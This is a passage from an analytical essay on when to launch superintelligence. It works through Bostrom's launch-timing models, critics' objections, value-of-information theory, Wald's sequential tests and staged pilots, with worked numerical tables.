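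Dangers that people create are probably greater, though nobody knows by how much. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 1 percent. Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to about 0.08 and 0.013 percent a year. Both figures include extinction caused by AI, and the model already counts part of that risk, the risk of a failed launch, as residual error. So k should be lower than these figures suggest.

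Permanently abandoning AI development could be a greater danger to the prize than extinction. Bostrom worries that a short pause could become a permanent ban. He compares the people in charge to someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, they may decide to wait a little longer.

Delays can keep recurring even if nobody is being inconsistent. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer a delay of decades, and their successors may then prefer another. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if a single developer or an international body controls the date.

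If the chance of permanent abandonment is 0.5 percent a year, on top of a 0.1 percent background risk, the group should launch after less than six years, with a 5.7 percent chance of error. The group could also reduce the risk of abandonment by agreeing in advance on what counts as safe enough. The strict rule increases that risk because it accepts no reducible error as safe enough.

The table shows how long the group should wait for various values of k, with a starting error of 10 percent and r at 0.1.

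| Hazard while waiting | k per year | Error at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies moving out of reach | 2 in 10¹⁰ | 2 in a billion | 177 years |
| Natural extinction, upper limit | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 91 years |
| Median superforecaster | 0.013% | 0.13% | 44 years |
| Median expert | 0.08% | 0.8% | 25 years |
| Background risk of 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 23 years |
| The same, with abandonment | 0.6% | 5.7% | 6 years |

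If k is above about 1.1 percent a year, the group should launch at once.

A known deadline doesn't fit the model of a constant hazard. Suppose a treaty will end the group's only chance to launch after five years. Unless the background risk is high, the group should refine until the deadline and then launch with an error of 6.1 percent, even if it would otherwise have waited until the error fell to 1 percent. If the group doesn't know when its chance will end, as with a developer's lead over its rivals, the yearly probability of losing that chance is part of k.

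### If progress is uneven

Refining may not reduce the error at a steady rate. Bostrom expects AI safety work to speed up sharply once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch, then slow down as they run out of problems they know how to solve.

Suppose the error falls from 10 percent to 1.4 percent in the first year, and then its rate of decline, r, drops to 0.02. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the tolerated error is now 4.8 percent, so the group should launch after that first year. If the error had kept falling at a rate of 0.1, the group should have waited until it reached 1 percent. Slow progress is a reason to accept more error, because each further year of waiting reduces the error less.

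The group also has to consider future progress. Suppose refining has stalled at an error of 10 percent, but a new test facility will open in two years and halve the error. Waiting for it adds only about 0.2 percentage points of background risk and removes five points of error, so the group should wait, even though today's rate of progress alone would favor launching now.

A pause in development counts as refining only if people do safety work during it. Otherwise r is zero. Bostrom adds that if chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development stops, a sudden jump in ability when development resumes could be more dangerous than steady progress. The chance of error would then rise during the pause.

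Choosing the wrong one of these two estimates of k lowers the group's chance of winning only slightly. If the superforecasters' figure is right but the group uses the experts' figure, it launches after 25 years instead of 44, and its chance of winning falls by 0.4 percentage points. If the experts are right and the group follows the superforecasters, its chance falls by 0.75 points. For an astronomical prize, even these are huge expected losses, so a larger V can justify spending more money to estimate k, although it doesn't change the best launch date for a given k.

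### If the hazard depends on what people do

The model also assumes that the group's decision can't affect the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish between the risks of being at a given level of technology and the risks of developing the next one. If technology stops advancing while its present level remains dangerous, catastrophe is eventually certain.

Suppose the world has to pass through 50 years with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then 50 years at 0.5 percent, before it becomes safe. Its chance of getting through is 74 percent. If it develops twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level of hazard, and the chance rises to 86 percent. If it stays at the first level forever, it avoids the higher one but never becomes safe.

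Faster development doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of catastrophe if development itself is dangerous. If each new technology carries the same risk however quickly people introduce it, going faster would make a catastrophe come sooner but no less likely. If developing several technologies at once makes each more dangerous, going faster increases the total risk. The risk from a launch is a development risk, so this part of the argument gives no reason to rush it.

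Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also allows richer societies to spend more on safety, so the hazard can rise at first and then fall. They believe the model answers Thorstad's criticism of an earlier draft, but the result assumes that governments will respond sensibly to the danger. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), argues that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually positive.

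This supports progress in general, but it can also support waiting longer before a particular launch. Suppose k is 0.1 percent a year now, and the group expects better vaccines and safer politics to lower it to 0.01 percent in 20 years. The group should then wait 46 years instead of 23 and launch with an error of 0.1 percent.

The hazard could also rise. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of superintelligence might spread bioweapons or provoke a major war. If k reached 2 percent a year, the tolerated error would be 17 percent.

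### When near-certainty is still worth waiting for

The argument for near-certainty holds when k is very small compared with r. The group's prize must be safe from other catastrophes, the group must be able to resume the project after any pause, and refining must keep reducing the chance of error for long enough.

These conditions are very hard to meet when the prize is the whole future. If the risk of natural extinction were at its upper limit, asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers alone would make k nearly 6,000 times as large as the loss of galaxies does. A group that faced this risk and still held out for a one-in-a-billion chance of error would wait about 90 years too long.

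But the group can change k. With a starting error of 10 percent, halving a background risk of 0.1 percent raises the chance of winning from 96.7 to 98 percent, exactly as much as doubling the speed of refining. Faster refining shortens the best wait before launch from 23 years to 15, while halving the risk lengthens it to 30.

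## How long should we wait if only people alive today count?

For people now alive, the main risk of waiting is dying of illness or old age before the launch. On a person-affecting view, anyone who dies before then loses everything the launch would have given them. Their yearly risk of dying this way is far higher than the yearly risk of human extinction, so on this view it is acceptable to launch with a much higher chance of error.

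### Surgery or Russian roulette

Opponents of building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison and prefers heart surgery, because refusing to launch isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

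His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, and so could expect about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

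(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 percent. If the launch would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent, or 67 percent if those lives were also twice as good.

The 97 percent figure comes from a choice between launching and never launching, so it gives no guidance to a group that could make the launch safer by waiting.

### The best date for people now alive

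To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a success. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

This is the earlier balance between error and delay with new numbers. The hazard of waiting is m₀, or 1 in 40 a year. A year of present life is worth m₁, or 1/1,400, of the prize. The group should launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), or immediately if it is already lower.

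Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, so r = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The tolerated risk is then 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6 percent. Reaching it takes ln(0.5 / 0.186) / 0.105, or about 9.4 years, which matches the wait Bostrom lists for this case. Another of his entries looks like a mistake. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, he lists 14.3 years, the same as for an 80 percent risk, but the formula gives about 31.

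Launching immediately at 50 percent risk would give people alive today an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 9.4 years would raise this to about 910. Waiting until the risk is 1 percent would take 37 years and lower the average to about 570, less than launching immediately. Reaching a one-in-a-billion risk would take 190 years. Fewer than 1 percent of people alive today would live to see that launch, and the average for everyone alive today would be 52 years, hardly better than never launching.

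The table gives some of Bostrom's other results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work progresses slowly but steadily. If progress is fast, the group soon finishes most of the useful work. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths.

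The figure of 1,400 years, which several commenters on the online version of Bostrom's paper thought arbitrary, matters less than they suggest. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the tolerated risk in the 50 percent case would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent.

The assumption of a constant death rate matters much more. A rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. With a rate of 0.8 percent, the tolerated risk would be about 6 percent and the wait about 20 years. That wait is too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The best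 wait is between 9 and 20 years, far less than near-certainty would take.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom next makes people's preferences more realistic. The table follows the 50 percent case as he adds each assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
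| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Extra years of life have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Discounting delays the launch because it reduces the value of the extra years that success would bring. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 expected years after a successful launch are worth about 33 years of life today, and the 40 expected years of present life are worth about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as present life, compared with 35 times as much without discounting. But if life after the launch is much better, impatient people want to reach it sooner. If it is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

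To account for diminishing returns, Bostrom raises the discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value from studies of how people trade length of life against risk. Someone with this utility function would refuse a coin flip between death and twice as many years, but would accept it if winning gave 2.6 times as many. The function has no upper limit, and someone whose utility from a long life had a low limit would be more cautious, for the same reason that Jones's comfortable consumers accept little risk for faster growth.

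Medical progress could change the best launch date far more than any of these assumptions. If new treatments cut the death rate by 90 percent before the launch, the best wait in the simplest version of the model would be 32 years, with a risk of 1.7 percent at launch. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are without superintelligence.

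Some commenters considered this a serious gap, and others asked why he had left out cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it worked, people who died before the launch might not miss it. Bostrom replied that progress in either field would lengthen the best wait, but that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and research on ageing has moved slowly. Including a probability for each would still have improved the model, since it tolerates risk mainly because it assumes people will keep dying at the present rate.

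### The old, the sick and the poor

One launch date has to suit people with very different prospects. If we apply the same formula and treat the yearly risk of death as constant, the best wait in the 50 percent case is about four months for a person with ten years left and almost 13 years for a person with 60 years left. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

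Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off, a view called *prioritarianism*, favours an earlier launch. Life expectancy is lower in poor countries, which is a reason to launch sooner, and he finds that these countries' younger populations only partly offset this.

The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, old people get extra weight and the launch should come sooner, but if it is having lived only a short time, young people get extra weight and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects the second idea with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50, and he sees no reason to favour the 10-year-old.

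Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70, so that later years add little. This would justify a much longer wait, since the old would gain little from a launch and the young could lose the years that matter most. He thinks the view is plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence would relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but we can't infer from it how much anyone would value a thousandth year.

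### A short pause once the system exists

So far we have assumed that the group could launch whenever it liked. In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build the system from any pause between finishing and launching it. He expects safety work to go fastest early in the pause, when the finished system could help.

In one scenario in Bostrom's model, the system already exists, and its risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year after that. An initial risk of 50 percent then falls to 35 percent in under four months and to 26 percent after 1.3 years, which is the best time to launch. Another year of work would lower the risk by only 1.3 percentage points, and 2.5 percent of people would die during that year. The best pause is under four months if the initial risk is 5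 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent.

Under the model, if the group can also speed up the building, it should often do so and then pause before launch, advice Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, and safety work during that time would reduce a 50 percent risk by 5 percent a year. Under the model, the group should build the system immediately, if it could, and launch after a pause of 1.3 years. If the initial risk were 95 percent, it should take the full five years to build and then pause for another five.

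The case for a pause near the end is stronger than the case for hurrying beforehand. The model assumes that building faster reduces the time for ordinary safety work by some years but doesn't make the system itself more dangerous. In practice, a hurried project might choose a design that is harder to make safe, or skip the preparation that makes the pause productive. If hurrying added even a few percentage points of risk, it could cancel much of the benefit of an earlier launch.

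### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom sets aside the impersonal view and more exotic matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. He writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempt to delay it could drive the work underground, shift it to the military, or lead to oppressive enforcement.

He is most favourable to a pause in which a leading developer uses up some of its head start, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, while a government moratorium or an international ban might never end. These are reasons to distrust some ways of waiting, but they don't show that the best date is early. The critics mostly object that a count of life-years leaves out much of what people alive today want.

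### What people want besides a longer life

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's online version, pointed out that people also care about their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and living in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he sees the person-affecting view as one possible part of a more complicated view, not as the correct one, and wanted to find out what it implies. He had argued in the paper that parents may accept a delay for their children's sake, but children may accept more risk for their parents' sake, so the two roughly cancel.

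That answer doesn't account for the wish for humanity to survive, which Bostrom left for a separate analysis of existential risk. But people alive today have this wish. Someone who believes that only existing people matter can still count it as a loss to those people if the launch destroys everything they hoped would outlast them. Without such wishes, the model covers only how long people live, which is just part of their interests.

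Oliver Habryka, another commenter, made a similar objection and added that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. That is true only if the gamble raised their life expectancy, and a sufficiently tiny chance would not. A medieval king with 20 years left would need more than a 2 percent chance of living another 1,000 years to justify risking everyone's immediate death. But at 3 percent, the simple calculation would have justified the gamble, even though losing it would have prevented the birth of everyone who has lived since.

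Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and often leave future ones large debts. Habryka agreed that people care less about the future but denied that they are indifferent to extinction. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Still, the model gives no weight to concern for humanity's survival, so adding even a modest amount could change the best date considerably.

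Other readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch would be worse than death by the same amount that a successful one would be better, the tolerated risk halves, as before. In the 50 percent case, it falls to 9.3 percent, and the best wait grows to about 16 years.

### Who gets to decide

Most people would have no say in the launch, unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also guesses that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.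 He offers no survey to support this, and people do accept larger risks in surgery, though usually when they are already ill.

Bostrom replied to Kulveit on the problem of consent that analysing a patient's options can inform the decision without taking it away from the patient, and that the same is true for AI, whoever ought to decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open what to do when the best date for an 80-year-old exposes a 20-year-old to a risk the younger person would reject. Averaging their life expectancies doesn't settle whose preference should prevail.

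Haggstrom calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one view implies. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The paper's conclusion states the restriction before calling surgery the right analogy, so a careful reader shouldn't be misled. But the analogy is more memorable than the restriction, and people will often repeat it without mentioning that it applies only to existing people.

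### Killing some people or risking everyone

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of people whom the launch kills. The model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a randomly chosen 97 percent of people. Either way, if the survivors live another 1,400 years, each person can expect 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 they can expect now.

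Few people would agree to kill 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live longer. Anyone who wants humanity to survive has a reason to think the first launch is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors. The comparison is also uncomfortable in the 50 percent case, where launching at the best date corresponds to killing nearly one person in five.

When a reader raised this objection, Bostrom answered that the 97 percent limit is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and that he had not called such a risk acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes match. The lottery would also leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they rely on values that life expectancy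 leaves out, and the reader had objected that such values matter.

### The same launch on the impersonal view

On the impersonal view, a person's death before the launch is still a loss, but only a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole takes away the future that later people could enjoy. If the launch's risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year as before, the two views give very different answers about how long to wait.

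| | People alive today | All future people |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard of waiting | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Tolerated risk at launch | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Best wait | 9.4 years | 38 years |

People who hold either view can agree about how dangerous the system is and how quickly it is becoming safer, but still disagree about when to launch, because the date determines who bears the loss. Launching after 38 years instead of 9.4 raises humanity's chance of reaching the vast future from 81 to 95 percent, but lowers the life expectancy of people now alive from about 910 years to 565.

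A compromise may require less sacrifice than these figures suggest, because moving the launch slightly from the best date has little effect on life expectancy. One commenter on Bostrom's post recalculated his results for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from 18.6 to about 6 percent. In the 50 percent case, the same sacrifice would extend the wait to nearly 20 years and raise humanity's chance of success from 81 to 92 percent, about three quarters of the improvement that the impersonal view requires.

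People can reach this compromise only if they give weight to each view separately. If they add up lives instead, 10²³ future people outweigh eight billion present ones, and the best wait is again 38 years.

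## When is one more check worth its cost?

In the models of waiting, refining steadily lowers the residual error at a known rate. In practice, a group preparing a launch decides on one check at a time, and many checks provide information about the system without changing it. The *value of information* from such a check is how much better the group can expect its decision to turn out if it sees the result first. The check is worth making if that value is greater than the check's cost.

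### Why free evidence doesn't hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a puzzle about a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, both are correct, so it is unclear why the bettor should prefer the second. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in 1967 with a short proof, which Torsell (2024) sets out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

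Someone has to choose an act and can first make an observation that costs nothing. For each act j and each possible result k, let f(j, k) be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected utility of the act given that result. A person who doesn't look has to pick one act for all results, and the best they can get is

max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)].

A person who looks can pick the best act for each result, and gets

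sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)].

Leaving aside the effort and delay a check involves, the expected value of choosing after the check is never lower than that of choosing without it, because a person who has looked can still do whatever they would have done without looking. It is higher unless one act would be best whatever the result.

Torsell finds several earlier versions of the argument. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in an unpublished note, the logician Janina Hosiasson published another in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem in 1954. Good acknowledged a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, which covers the value of sample information.

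Good's theorem partly supports the strict rule. If checking takes no time, money or other resources, the group can't expect to do worse by making another check, so only the use of those resources can give it a reason to stop. But the theorem gives no reason to continue once every possible result would lead to the same act, however much uncertainty remains.

The theorem also assumes that checking doesn't change the value of the available acts. Pruss (2026) points out that starting a car to test it uses petrol, which can reduce the value of a bet on that car by more than the information is worth. Similarly, a live trial of a dangerous system could cause the accident the group fears. According to Wheeler, the traditional Bayesian reply is that apparent exceptions to the theorem involve a hidden cost of learning, and that someone who counts this cost faces an ordinary trade-off.

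Imprecise beliefs create a harder exception. A group has such beliefs if, for example, it can say only that the chance of a fault is between one in a million and one in a thousand. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem doesn't hold for people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. This matters for a launch because few groups could honestly give a single figure for a very small risk.

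### A test before the launch

Suppose a successful launch gains 100 units of value, a failed one loses 1,000, and not launching gains nothing. There is a 1 percent chance of a fault that would make the launch fail. Launching at once has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. Launching is better than giving up as long as the chance of a fault is below G / (G + L), where G is the gain and L the loss. Here that threshold is about 9.1 percent.

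A test gives an alarm for 90 percent of faulty systems and 5 percent of sound ones. An alarm raises the chance of a fault to 15.4 percent, so the group should cancel. A pass lowers it to about 0.1 percent, so the group should launch. Acting on the test avoids a failed launch 0.9 percent of the time, which saves an expected 9. It also cancels a sound launch 4.95 percent of the time, which loses an expected 4.95. The test is therefore worth 4.05, compared with 10 for a perfect test.

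Suppose the system passes and the group considers a second test of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first test's. An alarm would raise the chance of a fault from 0.1 percent to only 1.9 percent, still well below 9.1 percent, so the group would launch anyway. The second test is therefore worth nothing, even though it would catch 90 percent of the remaining faults.

If the first test gives an alarm, the value of the same second test rises to 65. The second test would pass about 82 percent of the time, and a pass would lower the chance of a fault from 15.4 to 1.9 percent, so the group could launch instead of giving up.

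Multiplying both payoffs by a million makes the first test worth 4.05 million, so the group should be willing to give up far more for it. But after a pass on the first test, the second is still worth nothing, because the 9.1 percent limit depends only on the ratio of the gain to the loss. Even enormous stakes don't justify another check if no result would change the decision.

Two tests can also be worth something together when neither is worth anything alone. Suppose that after the first pass, the group could run up to two more tests and would cancel only if both gave alarms. Two alarms would raise the chance of a fault to about 26 percent. This plan is worth about 0.61 before testing costs. At 0.5 per test, always running both would cost 1. But the group needs the last test only if the one before it gives an alarm, which happens about 5 percent of the time, so the average cost is about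 0.53. A group that considers only the next test would miss this small gain.

### When only the loss grows

If the loss from a failed launch grows while the gain stays at 100, the decision changes. The table shows what happens when only one test is available.

| Loss if the launch fails | Best act without the test | Value of the test | Best act with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | launch | 0 | launch whatever the result |
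| 1,000 | launch | 4.05 | launch only after a pass |
| 10,000 | cancel | 84.05 | launch only after a pass |
| 50,000 | cancel | 44.05 | launch only after a pass |
| 100,000 | cancel | 0 | cancel whatever the result |

The test is useless when the loss is small, because the group would launch even after an alarm. It is also useless when the loss is very large, because a pass would still leave too much risk. In between, the test is worth most when the group is unsure whether to launch. With a loss of 10,000, a second test after a pass is also worth running and adds about 4.6.

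*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this pattern for AI agents that act on stored information. In its example, an agent that saved a delivery address sixty days ago should use it without checking to send routine documents but confirm it before sending something valuable. If the only available check is unreliable and the possible loss is large enough, the agent should skip the check and decline to act. The paper builds on a 1966 point by the engineer Ronald Howard that information has value only if it can change the decision.

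They tested a method based on this principle in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where AI agents use software tools. The method reduced the average cost of checking by 34 percent compared with a fixed policy that had the same information. By the paper's measures, both policies let through all the safe actions and none of the harmful ones.

So a group facing a very large loss may need many checks before it can launch. If it can run only one, it may be better off giving up the launch without spending resources on the check.

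### How many tests do larger stakes require?

According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, this question dates from the Second World War, when Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. They were given a statistical problem that led Abraham Wald to develop *sequential analysis*, in which the tester decides after each observation whether to stop or take another. Wald set out the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

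Wald's test compares two hypotheses, for example that a system is sound or that it is faulty. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. The tester sets upper and lower limits on the odds in advance and stops when the odds reach either one. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

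The limits depend on the costs of mistakes and observations. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) characterises the best rule for a general version of the problem, in which one can stop and act at any stage or continue sampling at a cost.

In *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, Heesen (2013) works out a simple case in which a scientist wants to know whether a proposition is true. Each observation costs c and points to the correct answer with probability 1 − ε, and a wrong conclusion costs β. If the scientist initially thinks the proposition is equally likely to be true or false, the best rule is to keep observing until the observations on one side outnumber those on the other by a number k that grows with β/c.

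Suppose each observation multiplies the odds by 20 in one direction or the other, so ε is 1/21. The table gives the results of Heesen's formulas for this case.

| Cost of a mistake ÷ cost of one observation | Lead needed (k) | Chance of error on stopping | Average number of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 3.3 |
| 10⁶ | 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 5.5 |
| 10⁹ | 7 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 7.7 |
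| 10¹² | 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 11 |
| 10³³ | 26 | 1 in 7 × 10³³ | 29 |

As the stakes grow, the tolerated error shrinks roughly in proportion. For large stakes, it is between about 0.06 and 1.2 times c/β. But the number of observations grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. Multiplying the stakes by 10³⁰ raises the required lead from 3 to 26. The scientist needs 23 more observations that agree because 20²³ is about 10³⁰.

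This is the best case for demanding near-certainty. If a check costs a fixed sum of money, astronomical stakes justify reducing the error to almost nothing, which takes a few dozen tests rather than centuries of work. Heesen draws the opposite lesson for ordinary questions. If a mistake is no worse than having to make 13 observations, the scientist should make at most one observation, and even if it is as bad as having to make 100, they should never wait for a lead greater than four.

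The result depends on two assumptions that a launch may not satisfy. The first is that the observations are independent. If the tests share a flaw, a faulty system could pass all 26.

The second assumption, that the cost of an observation stays fixed as the stakes grow, fails when delay puts the prize at risk. If each test takes a month and the hazard of losing the prize is 0.1 percent a year, each test loses about 1/12,000 of the prize in expectation. If a mistake loses about the whole prize, β/c is about 12,000 whatever the prize is worth, which calls for a lead of four and a chance of error of about one in 160,000. A prize 10³⁰ times larger would not justify any more tests. When the prize is very valuable, the time each test takes therefore matters much more than its price.

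### The value of keeping a choice open

A group can also learn by waiting for information to arrive. Suppose that in the same example, with payoffs of 100 and −1,000, researchers elsewhere will find out within a year whether the system has a fault. Launching now is worth 89. Waiting, then launching only if the system is sound, is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the group should wait. The extra 10 is the *option value* of waiting.

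The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, developed this idea in 1974 for projects such as building on wild land. People can preserve the land this year and still build next year, but they can't restore what was there once they build. Building therefore also gives up the chance to use what people learn later, which is a loss even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

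Option value doesn't always favour waiting, because delay can be irreversible too. If the group might lose its chance to launch during the year, waiting is better only while the probability of that is below 10.1 percent. If the year could instead bring a disaster as bad as a failed launch, the limit falls to 0.9 percent.

In climate policy, both waiting and acting can be irreversible. A government that waits for better forecasts before cutting emissions can't easily take back the carbon dioxide released in the meantime, while one that builds expensive clean power stations can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be small. Irreversibility alone therefore can't settle when to act. The government also has to compare what each choice would rule out and consider whether useful information will arrive in time. The option to wait has no value if nobody will learn anything during the delay.

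### Launching in stages

A smaller, reversible version of the act may be the best test. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait a year to see how much AI improves. The firm can't recover the cost of installation, and a system installed now captures only part of the later improvement. A pilot earns nothing immediately, but it teaches the firm how to use AI, and the firm can abandon it.

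Suppose AI is worth 1 a year to a firm today and next year will be worth either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Installing it costs 2. A system installed now captures half of any improvement, so installing now is worth 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. Waiting is also worth 0.5, because there is a 50 percent chance that the firm will install AI worth 3 at a cost of 2, and otherwise it does nothing. A pilot that costs 0.25 and makes the firm 50 percent better at using AI is worth 1.

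If next year's AI is instead worth either 0.5 or 3.5, the average stays the same but the uncertainty grows. Installing now is still worth 0.5, while the value of waiting rises to 0.75 and the value of the pilot to about 1.4. Both rise because the firm can still decline to install if the news is bad. In Tewari's model, the pilot beats waiting only if the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone isn't a reason to run one.

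The model leaves out catastrophes, and a pilot can lose no more than the cost of running it. For a dangerous launch, that limit depends on containment. Suppose our group can first run its system in a contained trial. If the system has a fault, the trial has an 80 percent chance of revealing it, with a loss of 50 instead of 1,000. The trial looks for real failures, so a sound system never causes a false alarm. The trial is worth 7.6, compared with 4.05 for the ordinary test.

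If one in ten of these failures spread beyond the trial and did the full damage, the trial would still be worth 6.8. But it would now have its own residual error of 0.08 percent. With a potential loss of a million instead of 1,000, that chance would mean an expected loss of 800, far more than the group could gain from a successful launch, so it shouldn't begin even the trial. Dividing a launch into stages helps if the early stages are recoverable and can reveal the faults that matter. Smaller trials can't reveal a fault that appears only at full scale.

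### A policy in place of a launch date

Bostrom's last model of when to launch superintelligence includes tests. When the system first exists, its risk of causing a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. The people in charge don't know which and treat all seven as equally likely, so their average estimate is 50 percent. Safety work then gradually lowers the true risk. Each time it has removed another 20 percent of the remaining risk, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

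After the first 20 percent cut, for instance, the average risk is 40 percent. It falls to about 24 percent if the system passes the test and rises to about 64 percent if it fails. The people in charge can decide whether to launch or wait every 0.05 years (about 18 days). Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from a final date, comparing the value of launching at each point with the value of waiting and making the best choice at each later point.

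He compares this policy with the best fixed pause for people who have the same initial uncertainty but no tests. The table gives the results for four of his eight scenarios. Progress in safety is fast for the first 1.3 years after the system exists, and the yearly rate in the first column applies for the next five years. In the last two scenarios, that rate also applies while developers are building the system. The waits begin when the system exists.

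| Scenario | Wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System exists now, risk falls 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| System exists now, 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| Five years to build, 10% a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
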